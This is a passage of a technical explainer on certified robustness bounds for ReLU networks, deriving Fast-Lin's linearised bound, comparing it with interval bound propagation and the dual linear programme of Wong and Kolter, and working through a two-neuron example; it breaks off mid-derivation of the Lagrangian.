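# Certified bounds from linearised neural networks: their equivalence with dual linear programmes, and why they are often vacuous

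## What a certified bound says and when it is vacuous

A certified bound for a neural network is a proven limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes by at most a stated amount. Researchers developed such bounds in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered enough to make a network misclassify them but too slightly for a person to notice. Defences tested only by experiment have a poor record. Wong and Kolter (2018) note in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before the review period ended. A proof covers every permitted change, including those that no attacker has tried.

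Wong and Kolter derive their proofs from the dual of a linear programme. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, instead enclose each nonlinear unit of the network between straight lines, which leaves a linear function whose minimum is easy to compute. With matching choices, the two methods give the same bound. For a network trained without regard to this bound, it is often valid but too loose to be useful.

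### The network, the ball and the margin

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates two operations. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values it receives and adds constants. Each unit then passes its sum through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, with $h^{(0)} = x$ for the input,

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \max(z^{(k)}, 0).$$

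The last layer omits the ReLU. Its outputs are scores, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The permitted inputs form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a given input $x_0$, and the ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual choice for images, each coordinate may change by at most $\epsilon$, so the ball is a box. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the absolute changes in all the coordinates may add up to at most $\epsilon$.

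The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's score. The prediction cannot change while every margin stays positive. Exact verification finds the minimum of each margin over the ball, and a certified bound is any number that provably lies at or below that minimum. If the bound is positive for every rival, the input is certified.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, so that the centre is $0$ and $\epsilon = 1$. The hidden units receive

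$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 0.5,$$

and the correct class has two rivals, with margins

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 0.8, \qquad B = 3.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

At the centre both hidden units output 0.5, so margin A is 1.8 and margin B is 2.5.

The true minimum of margin A is 0.8. A ReLU never outputs less than zero, so A cannot fall lower, and it equals 0.8 at $x = (-1, 0)$, where both units receive $-0.5$. Margin B is smallest when the units' total output is largest. If both units are on, $x_2$ cancels and their outputs add up to $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 + 1$, which is at most 3. If only one is on, the total is at most 2.5, and if neither is on, it is zero. So B never drops below $3.5 - 3 = 0.5$, a value it takes all along the edge $x_1 = 1$. Since both minima are positive, no permitted change of the input can alter this network's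 prediction, and a good method should be able to prove it.

### Relaxing the ReLU

Methods that avoid going through the cases need pre-activation bounds $(l, u)$ for each unit. These are proven lower and upper limits on the value $z$ that enters the unit, over all permitted inputs. In the first layer they follow directly from the weights. Both units in the example have $z = 0.5$ at the centre and weights of size 1 on each input, so $z$ ranges over $0.5 \pm 2\epsilon$, which is $[-1.5, 2.5]$ at $\epsilon = 1$. In deeper layers the limits must be calculated from earlier bounds, and errors in them affect every later calculation.

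A unit is stable if $l \ge 0$, in which case it is always on and passes its input through unchanged, or if $u \le 0$, in which case it is always off and outputs zero. Either way, it is linear on the ball in question. An unstable unit has $l < 0 < u$, so it is on for some inputs and may be off for others. Verification is difficult only because of unstable units. In the example, both units are unstable at $\epsilon = 1$. For any $\epsilon$ up to 0.25, both would be stable, so the whole network would be linear on the ball and the exact minimum of each margin could be computed in one line of arithmetic.

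For an unstable neuron, Wong and Kolter replace the equation $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the $(z, h)$ plane, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU's graph forms the two lower edges, and the upper edge is the straight line joining its endpoints. This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the graph between $l$ and $u$. With $l = -1.5$ and $u = 2.5$, the upper edge is $h \le 0.625\,(z + 1.5)$. At $z = 0$, where a real ReLU outputs zero, the relaxed unit may output anything up to 0.9375. A wider range between $l$ and $u$ makes the triangle bigger and gives an imagined adversary more outputs that no real input could produce.

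Every constraint is now linear: the input box, the layers' weighted sums, and the three inequalities for each unstable neuron. The margin is linear too, so minimising it is a linear programme.

### Linear programmes and weak duality

A linear programme asks for the smallest value of a linear function $c^\top v$ over all $v$ that satisfy a list of linear inequalities $Av \ge b$. Each such problem has a dual, which asks for the largest value of $b^\top y$ over all $y \ge 0$ with $A^\top y = c$. The entries of $y$ are weights, one for each inequality in the list. If one adds up the inequalities with these weights, the left-hand side turns into the original objective:

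$$c^\top v = y^\top A v \ge y^\top b.$$

That line proves weak duality, meaning that the value of any feasible dual solution is a lower bound on the original minimum. A feasible $y$ that is not optimal may give a weaker bound, but it still proves that bound, which is why it is called a dual certificate.

Margin A illustrates this. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the relaxed outputs of the two units, putting weight 1 on each of $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \ge 0$. Hence $A \ge 0.8$, and 0.8 is the true minimum of A. Splitting each unit's weight evenly between $h_i \ge 0$ and $h_i \ge z_i$ instead gives $h_1 + h_2 \ge (z_1 + z_2)/2 = x_1 + 0.5$. Since $x_1 \ge -1$, the bound becomes $A \ge 0.3$, which is weaker but still correct and enough to certify the input against rival A.

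A dual certificate can therefore be lower than the true minimum for two reasons. The weights may be a poor choice, leaving the certificate below the linear programme's optimum, and that optimum may itself be below the true minimum because the triangles admit outputs that the network cannot produce. Better weights fix only the first problem. Wong and Kolter accept somewhat weaker bounds from their choice of weights because the linear programme has a variable for every activation in the network, and solving it afresh for each image and rival class is impractical, whereas finding a decent feasible dual solution takes about one backward pass.

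### Why exact answers are costly

The hand calculation for margin B checked the on and off states of two unstable neurons. With $k$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^k$ combinations, and each is a separate linear programme. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take a few hours on a single input for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

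Complexity theory gives a reason to think that better algorithms will not remove this computational burden in general. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete: an attack, once found, is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades. The hardness comes from the nonlinearity. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that verification with ReLU layers is NP-hard and notes that a network of purely linear units reduces to a linear programme. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness even for a single hidden layer and a single output, which is the shape of each margin in the example.

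*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) constructs a ReLU network from a 3-SAT formula. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The network has four ReLUs for each clause. Three of them each contribute one third when their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts any amount by which their total exceeds one third. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly one third to the output and a violated clause adds nothing, and fractional inputs never give a higher output than the best assignment of zeros and ones. With $m$ clauses, the output can reach $m/3$ if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so anyone who can verify the network can solve 3-SAT.

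Under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly, Soltanalian proved that such networks remain hard when random Gaussian noise at a fixed level of $2^{-11}$ is added to every weight and bias. Their hardness therefore does not come only from the exact alignment of their weights. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that networks from ordinary training are usually hard.

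The minimum distortion $r_0$, the size of the smallest input change that alters the prediction, can be hard even to approximate with a guarantee. Let $r$ be a radius that a fast method certifies. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the ratio $r_0/r$ within $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for the $\ell_1$ norm, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. Their proof translates set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, into a question about networks. Bounding the output value looks no easier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

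Weng and colleagues added a corollary that excluded certain subexponential algorithms for the same approximation problem, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. The corollary no longer excludes those algorithms, because AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced its proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm, with a formalisation in the proof language Lean.

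The corollary is now unsupported, but it has not been shown false. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about everything researchers had derived from the hypothesis. He adds that the new algorithm does not help with some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much. It will not speed up any verifier in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The logarithmic limit on approximation is unaffected because it needs only P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in December 2026 according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational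 Complexity, 2026).

A fast method for computing certified bounds therefore cannot come with a useful guarantee, valid for all networks, about how loose the bounds will be. The bounds may be tight on one network and too loose to be useful on another, so one has to measure the looseness on each network.

### What counts as vacuous

Certified radius and certified error measure how well a method performs. The certified radius of an input is the largest $\epsilon$ at which the method certifies it. The certified error of a network at a fixed $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or the method fails to certify. It is an upper bound on the network's test error under any attack within the $\epsilon$-ball.

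A vacuous bound is valid but uninformative. For one input and one rival class, a lower bound on the margin is vacuous if it is zero or less. For a whole test set, a certified error is vacuous if it is no lower than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. No change of input affects such a classifier, so its certified error equals its ordinary error. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give this error as 99.9% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On ten equally common classes it would be 90%. Their own network, trained to be verifiably robust, had a certified error of 93.87% on shrunken ImageNet pictures. This guarantee covers only about six images in a hundred, so it is weak but not vacuous.

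A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, distinguish complete methods, which fail to certify only when an adversarial example exists, from incomplete ones, which may also fail because they are too loose. Linearised networks and dual certificates are incomplete. Weng and colleagues measured the resulting gap on a toy digit classifier with 20 neurons in each layer. Their method Fast-Lin certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031 over 100 images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the attacker's target. The true minimum distortion, computed with Reluplex, was 0.078. For perturbations between those two sizes, a typical image had no certificate even though no such attack existed.

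A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust either. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input a small step towards a wrong answer and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves. Gowal and colleagues show a picture of an eight for which 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts found no misclassification, while an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. The network's true worst-case error therefore lies between the error that PGD achieves and the certified error, and a large gap between them does not show which of the two is far from the true error.

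The crudest bound on margin B lets each hidden unit take its largest value, 2.5, whether or not both can do so at once. This gives $3.5 - 5 = -1.5$, which is vacuous, although the margin never falls below 0.5. The first unit reaches 2.5 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$, so no input can produce the worst case that the bound allows.

The same crude method works well on a smaller ball. For general $\epsilon$, its bound on margin B is $2.5 - 4\epsilon$, while the true minimum is $2.5 - 2\epsilon$. It therefore certifies the input against rival B at every $\epsilon$ below 0.625, half of the 1.25 at which the margin reaches zero. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the network, the method and $\epsilon$ together, so a certified error is meaningless without its $\epsilon$. Gowal and colleagues' 93.87% is for $\epsilon = 1/255$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is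 a single step for a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image. At any smaller $\epsilon$, the ball around such an image contains no other 8-bit image, so even a sound certificate protects against no change that could be stored in the file.

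## Computing a bound with a linearised network

Fast-Lin computes its bound without a linear programming solver. It replaces every unstable ReLU with a fixed slope and a free offset, which turns the network into a linear one whose worst case has a closed formula. Weng and colleagues derived the formula by carrying upper and lower lines through the layers and tracking signs. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives a derivation that is easier to follow. It uses a linear network in which one adversary alters the input and another at each unstable neuron adds a bounded amount to that neuron's output.

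### A slope and an offset for each neuron

Take a neuron with pre-activation bounds $l < 0 < u$. Fast-Lin encloses its ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$d\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; d\,z - d\,l, \qquad d = \frac{u}{u-l}.$$

The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line has the same slope and runs through the origin. Every value between them has the form

$$h = d\,z + \delta, \qquad 0 \le \delta \le s, \qquad s = \frac{-u\,l}{u-l},$$

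where $s$ is positive because $l$ is negative. A stable neuron needs no offset. Its slope is 1 if it is always on and 0 if it is always off, and in both cases $s = 0$. For the two hidden units of the running example at $\epsilon = 1$, $l = -1.5$ and $u = 2.5$, so $d = 2.5/4 = 0.625$ and $s = 3.75/4 = 0.9375$.

Between $l$ and $u$ the two lines enclose a parallelogram of area $-ul$, twice the area of the triangle. The added half contains outputs that no ReLU could produce. At $z = -1.5$, for example, the relaxed unit may output anything from $-0.9375$ to 0, while the real one outputs 0. In return, Fast-Lin gets a fixed slope, so a signal passing through either hidden unit is multiplied by 0.625 whichever input in the ball and offsets the adversaries choose.

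The resulting bound is valid because, for any permitted input, some choice of offsets makes the linearised network reproduce the real network's activations. At each unstable neuron, that offset is $\delta = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - d\,z$, where $z$ is the neuron's input in the real network, and it lies within the allowed range from 0 to $s$. The minimum over all inputs and offsets therefore cannot exceed the true minimum of the margin.

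### Unfolding the margin

Let the network have $K$ layers. Collect the slopes of layer $k$ in a diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ and its offsets in a vector $\delta^{(k)}$, and write $\delta^{(0)} = x - x_0$ for the change to the input. The linearised network is then

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = D^{(k)} z^{(k)} + \delta^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(0)} = x_0 + \delta^{(0)}.$$

The margin is $c^\top z^{(K)}$, where $c$ holds 1 for the correct class, $-1$ for the rival and 0 elsewhere. To see how much each perturbation matters, work back from the output. Let the row vector $a^{(k)}$ hold the coefficients with which the outputs of layer $k$ enter the margin. Then

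$$a^{(K-1)} = c^\top W^{(K)}, \qquad a^{(k-1)} = a^{(k)} D^{(k)} W^{(k)}.$$

Substituting one layer into the next turns the margin into

$$c^\top z^{(K)} = m_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} a^{(k)} \delta^{(k)}, \qquad m_0 = a^{(0)} x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} a^{(k)} D^{(k)} b^{(k)} + c^\top b^{(K)}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the linearised network's margin for the clean input $x_0$ when every offset is zero. It generally differs from the real network's margin at $x_0$ because the clean input also passes through the replacement slopes. In the example, $m_0$ is 1.425 for margin A, compared with 1.8 in the real network, and 2.875 for margin B, compared with 2.5.

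The remaining sum contains no products of one perturbation with another. An offset added in an early layer reaches the output through fixed slopes, so its effect does not depend on the other perturbations. The joint minimum is therefore the sum of the minima over each perturbation separately.

### The closed-form bound

If the coefficient $a_j^{(k)}$ at an unstable neuron is positive, a larger offset would raise the margin, so the worst offset is 0. If the coefficient is negative, the worst offset is the largest one allowed, $s_j^{(k)}$.

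At the input, the answer depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the adversary moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Under the $\ell_1$ norm the best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient. In general the loss is $\epsilon\,\|a^{(0)}\|_q$, where the $\ell_q$ norm is dual to the $\ell_p$ norm that defines the ball, meaning that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Adding the pieces gives Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin:

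$$\underline{m} = m_0 \;-\; \epsilon\,\|a^{(0)}\|_q \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_{j} s_j^{(k)} \min\!\big(a_j^{(k)},\, 0\big).$$

The second term is the reduction in the bound due to changes in the input. The third term, which is zero or negative, is the total reduction due to unstable neurons. Each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient contributes that coefficient times its largest offset. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this calculation matches the greedy dual algorithm of Wong and Kolter.

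For margin A, both hidden units enter with coefficient 1. The coefficients of the input are

$$a^{(0)} = 0.625\,(1, 1) + 0.625\,(1, -1) = (1.25,\ 0),$$

so $x_2$ cancels. The input adversary sets $x_1 = -1$ and lowers the margin by 1.25. Both offset coefficients are positive, which makes the third term zero. Hence

$$\underline{A} = 1.425 - 1.25 + 0 = 0.175,$$

well below the true minimum of 0.8 but positive, so it certifies the input against rival A. For margin B every sign is reversed. The input adversary sets $x_1 = 1$, and both offsets take their largest value:

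$$\underline{B} = 2.875 - 1.25 - 2 \times 0.9375 = -0.25.$$

The true minimum is 0.5, so rival B poses no threat, but Fast-Lin cannot prove it at this $\epsilon$.

Changing the norm shows how the slopes affect the bounds. Suppose that the permitted inputs form the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1, which lies inside the box. Each hidden unit now ranges over $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so $d$ rises to 0.75 and $s$ falls to 0.375. The bound on margin B improves to 0.5, which is exact. The bound on margin A worsens from 0.175 to 0.05, even though the adversary has fewer inputs available, because the steeper lower line lets the relaxed units output more negative values at the input that matters, $x = (-1, 0)$. Tighter pre-activation bounds always shrink the triangle, but they can change the slope of Fast-Lin's parallelogram in a way that loosens the final bound. Here the bound of 0.175 proved for the whole box still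 holds for the smaller ball.

### Finding the pre-activation bounds layer by layer

The formula requires $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. In the first layer they follow from the weights, as before. For deeper layers, Fast-Lin computes them by applying the same formula to each hidden neuron as if it were the network's output.

Let $M^{(k,i)}$ be the matrix of coefficients with which the outputs of layer $i$ enter the pre-activations of layer $k$, and let $g^{(k)}$ be the pre-activations that the linearised network gives for the clean input with all offsets at zero. The bounds for neuron $j$ in layer $k$ are

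$$l_j^{(k)} = g_j^{(k)} - \epsilon\,\|M_{j,:}^{(k,0)}\|_q + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \sum_{r} s_r^{(i)} \min\!\big(M_{j,r}^{(k,i)},\, 0\big),$$

$$u_j^{(k)} = g_j^{(k)} + \epsilon\,\|M_{j,:}^{(k,0)}\|_q + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \sum_{r} s_r^{(i)} \max\!\big(M_{j,r}^{(k,i)},\, 0\big).$$

Because the upper and lower lines are parallel, the same coefficients serve both formulas. The complete procedure runs as follows.

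1. Pass the clean input through the first layer's weights, then add and subtract $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of each neuron's weights. The resulting $l$ and $u$ are exact.
2. Use $l$ and $u$ to set each neuron's slope $d$ and largest offset $s$.
3. Multiply these slopes into the coefficient matrices for the next layer.
4. Compute $l$ and $u$ for every neuron in that layer from the two formulas above.
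5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last hidden layer, then set its slopes and offsets and compute the margin bound for each rival class.

Weng and colleagues recommend bounding the margin, the correct class's score minus the rival's, as a single quantity in the last step. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting can give a looser bound, because it allows one input to lower the correct class's score and a different input to raise the rival's.

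The order of the steps matters because looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the layers after it. Suppose that margin B were a hidden value feeding a further ReLU. Its true range is from 0.5 to 3.5, so that ReLU would always be on and pass its input through unchanged. Fast-Lin's lower bound is $-0.25$ and its upper bound is $2.875 + 1.25 = 4.125$. Because of the slack from the two earlier neurons, it would treat this neuron as unstable, give it a slope of about 0.943 and allow a third adversarial offset, of up to 0.236, that has no counterpart in the real network.

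### What the calculation costs

Almost all the work lies in the coefficient matrices. They obey

$$M^{(k,k-1)} = W^{(k)}, \qquad M^{(k+1,i)} = W^{(k+1)} D^{(k)} M^{(k,i)} \quad (i < k),$$

so a program can save the products for one layer and multiply them by $W^{(k+1)} D^{(k)}$ to obtain those for the next. This reuse works because Fast-Lin's slopes depend only on the neuron where they apply. With different slopes for the upper and lower lines, the right choice at a neuron would depend on the sign of its coefficient, and hence on the output that one wants to bound. The clean pre-activations also accumulate forwards, through $g^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} D^{(k)} g^{(k)} + b^{(k+1)}$, at the price of one matrix-vector product per layer.

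If every layer has $n$ neurons, updating the matrices for layer $k$ takes $k - 1$ products of two $n \times n$ matrices. Over $K$ layers this comes to roughly $K^2/2$ products, each needing about $n^3$ multiplications. The total is polynomial in $n$ and $K$, but far larger than the number of multiplications needed to run the network once.

For a single margin, working backwards takes less computation. The recursion $a^{(k-1)} = a^{(k)} D^{(k)} W^{(k)}$ operates on a single row throughout, so each layer takes about $n^2$ multiplications. Multiplying the weight matrices together first gives the same answer but takes about $n^3$ multiplications per layer, a thousand times as many in a network with a thousand neurons per layer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) likens this backward pass to the one that computes gradients in training, and states that the two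 take about the same time. The comparison holds once the pre-activation bounds are known. Bounding all the hidden neurons requires one row for each neuron, which leads to large matrix products.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an outer forward pass with an inner backward pass. The outer pass visits the layers in order. At each one, the inner pass works back to the input, alternating between replacing activations with lines and substituting a layer's weights. The paper's system builds on CROWN, a close relative of Fast-Lin that allows the two lines to have different slopes. It adds a cryptographic proof that the owner of a secret network did this calculation correctly, so that a customer can trust the certificate without seeing the weights. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, the paper reports that producing a proof takes five minutes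 and checking it takes ten seconds.

Memory can limit the computation before time does. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that CROWN needed more than 12 gigabytes to verify a single image on a small four-layer convolutional network. It needs so much because the coefficient matrix between two layers has one entry for every pair of neurons, and convolutional layers contain many neurons even when they have few weights. Lyu and colleagues reduce memory use by stopping the backward pass early and inserting the linear bounds already computed for the layer where it stops. If each pass goes back only one layer, time and memory grow linearly with the size of the network, but the bound is usually looser. Another shortcut is to compute the hidden layers' bounds with interval arithmetic, which leaves only the final backward pass.

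### From a bound to a certified radius

Each calculation tests whether the bound is positive at one value of $\epsilon$, so finding a certified radius takes a binary search. If the bound is positive, the next trial uses a larger $\epsilon$; otherwise it uses a smaller one. Each trial starts again from the first layer, because a new $\epsilon$ changes every $l$ and $u$, and therefore all the slopes. Weng and colleagues allowed at most 15 trials for each image and target class. The radius against all rivals is the smallest of the radii against each one.

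For the example one can write the bounds as functions of $\epsilon$. Once the units are unstable, which happens at $\epsilon = 0.25$, they are

$$\underline{A}(\epsilon) = 1.05 + \frac{0.125}{\epsilon} - \epsilon, \qquad \underline{B}(\epsilon) = 2.75 - 3\epsilon.$$

A search that starts at $\epsilon = 1$ fails to certify the input at that value, because the bound on B is $-0.25$. At 0.5 the bounds are 0.8 and 1.25, so the input is certified. Certification also succeeds at 0.75 and 0.875 but fails at 0.9375. The search converges to $11/12$, or about 0.917, whereas the true limit is 1.25.

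The search returns a certified radius even if the bound does not always decrease as $\epsilon$ grows, because the bound was positive at the value returned. That certificate also covers every smaller ball with the same centre. The only risk is that the search misses a larger radius that the method would have certified.

### Comparison with interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a cheaper way to bound the same network. It carries only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and forgets how the neurons depend on the input. If the outputs of one layer lie between $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$, the limits for the next layer's pre-activations are

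$$l = W_+ \underline{h} + W_- \overline{h} + b, \qquad u = W_+ \overline{h} + W_- \underline{h} + b,$$

where $W_+$ keeps the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Applying the ReLU to $l$ and $u$ gives the limits on the outputs, and the process continues to the last layer.

In the example, IBP is the crude method that earlier gave $-1.5$ for margin B. For margin A it gives 0.8, the exact minimum.

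| | Margin A, ε = 1 | Margin B, ε = 1 | Radius against both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.175 | −0.25 | 0.917 |
| IBP | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.625 |

IBP gives the better bound on margin A because its lower limit for a ReLU is zero, while Fast-Lin's lower line falls below zero for negative inputs. Fast-Lin does better on margin B because it keeps the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the opposite effects of $x_2$ on the two units cancel. IBP counts the full effect of $x_2$ twice, even at $\epsilon = 0.25$, where both units are on throughout the ball. There Fast-Lin gives the exact value of 2 for margin B, while IBP gives only 1.5. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that linear bound propagation introduces no error on compositions of linear functions.

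Since both bounds are valid, we can take the better one for each margin. At $\epsilon = 1$ this gives 0.8 for margin A and $-0.25$ for margin B, so rival B is still not ruled out. Lyu and colleagues show that IBP is a special case of bounding with lines, in which the lines are flat, and prove that a suitable choice of slopes always does at least as well as IBP. Fast-Lin's fixed slope can do worse than IBP, as it does for margin A.

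*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) compares two verifiers that also show the value of keeping the dependence on the input. ReluVal tracks each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs where it can, but uses a coarse approximation at an undecided ReLU. Its successor, Neurify, keeps part of the dependence there too, and was on average 20 times faster on a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks. The better bounds do not explain all of this speedup, because Neurify also changed how it divides a problem into cases when a bound is inconclusive.

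### The original results

Fast-Lin's main attraction in 2018 was its speed. Weng and colleagues found that it took an average of 6 milliseconds per image on a digit classifier with three layers and 20 neurons in each hidden layer, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and with a random wrong class as the target. Reluplex took 11.6 hours to find the exact answer.

They also compared Fast-Lin with a commercial solver that solved the linear programme of the triangle relaxation. On the smaller toy network, with two layers, solving that programme in full at every layer raised the average certified radius only from 0.0309 to 0.0319, still less than half the true minimum distortion. For this network, most of the shortfall came from relaxing the neurons one at a time, and little from Fast-Lin's wider parallelogram. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, however, Fast-Lin's radius was 32% below the one from the full programme.

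The exact answer could not be computed for larger networks, so a successful attack gives the upper limit instead. The table shows averages for these networks over 100 test images, again with random targets and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR of small colour photographs. Times are per image on one processor core.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | Linear programme radius | Size of attack found | Fast-Lin time | Linear programme time |
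|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.0082 | not feasible | 0.130 | 2.3 s | not feasible |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, 2,048 wide | 0.0017 | not feasible | 0.024 | 26 s | not feasible |
| CIFAR, 6 layers, 2,048 wide | 0.0009 | not feasible | 0.019 | 37 s | not feasible |
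| CIFAR, 7 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.0013 | not feasible | 0.022 | 11 s | not feasible |

Where both methods ran, Fast-Lin came within 9% of the solver's radius and was 47 to 133 times faster. It also certified much larger radii than an older method, which multiplies the most that each layer can stretch its input. On the three-layer network, the older method certified a radius of only 0.00007.

The attack found adversarial examples at about four times the certified radius on the shallowest network and about 21 times on the six-layer one. The true minimum distortion lies between the certified radius and the attack's distortion, so these ratios are upper limits on Fast-Lin's looseness. But on the two-layer toy network, the same kind of attack came within 4% of the exact minimum, so much of the gap on the larger networks is probably due to the looseness of the bound.

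Later verifiers kept the method's structure but changed its details. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls such linear bounds the basis of state-of-the-art neural network verification. Fast-Lin's parallel lines are also still used, sometimes under another name. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives both lines the same slope and the lower one a zero intercept, and describes this as a common strategy in CROWN. A paper that reports "CROWN bounds" may therefore have computed Fast-Lin's, and only its formula for the lower slope shows which it used.

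## Deriving the same bound from the dual linear programme

Wong and Kolter start from the linear programme over the triangle relaxation, which Fast-Lin never uses. They take the programme's dual and obtain a feasible solution to it from a single backward pass through the network. For one choice of slope, and with the same pre-activation bounds, their certificate equals Fast-Lin's bound.

### The programme and its multipliers

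The programme minimises the margin $c^\top z^{(K)}$ over the input $h^{(0)}$ and all the values $z^{(k)}$ and $h^{(k)}$ inside the relaxed network. The dual gives each constraint a weight, called its multiplier.

| Constraint | Where it applies | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ | every layer | $\nu^{(k)}$, of either sign |
| $h^{(0)} \le x_0 + \epsilon$ | input | $\xi^+ \ge 0$ |
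| $-h^{(0)} \le -x_0 + \epsilon$ | input | $\xi^- \ge 0$ |
| $-h \le 0$ | each unstable neuron | $\mu \ge 0$ |
| $z - h \le 0$ | each unstable neuron | $\tau \ge 0$ |
| $-uz + (u-l)h \le -ul$ | each unstable neuron | $\lambda \ge 0$ |

The last three rows are the edges of the triangle, with $\mu$ and $\tau$ belonging to the two lower edges and $\lambda$ to the upper one. A stable neuron needs no such multipliers, because one can substitute $h = z$ or $h = 0$ directly. The multiplier on an equality may have either sign, since an equality is equivalent to two opposite inequalities.

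Next, move everything in each constraint to the left-hand side, multiply by the constraint's multiplier and add the result to the margin. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L = c^\top z^{(K)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu^{(k)\top}\big(z^{(k)} - W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} - b^{(k)}\big) + \xi^{+\top}\big(h^{(0)} - x_0 - \epsilon\big) + \xi^{-\top}\big(x_0 - \epsilon - h^{(0)}\big)$$

$$\qquad + \sum_{\text{unstable}} \Big[ -\mu h + \tau (z - h) + \lambda\big(-uz + (u-l)h + ul\big) \Big].$$

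At any point that satisfies the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative, so $L$ is at most the margin. The minimum of $L$ over all values of $z$ and $h$ is therefore a lower bound on the margin. Since $L$ is linear in $z$ and $h$, this minimum is finite only if the multipliers make every coefficient of $z$ and $h$ zero.

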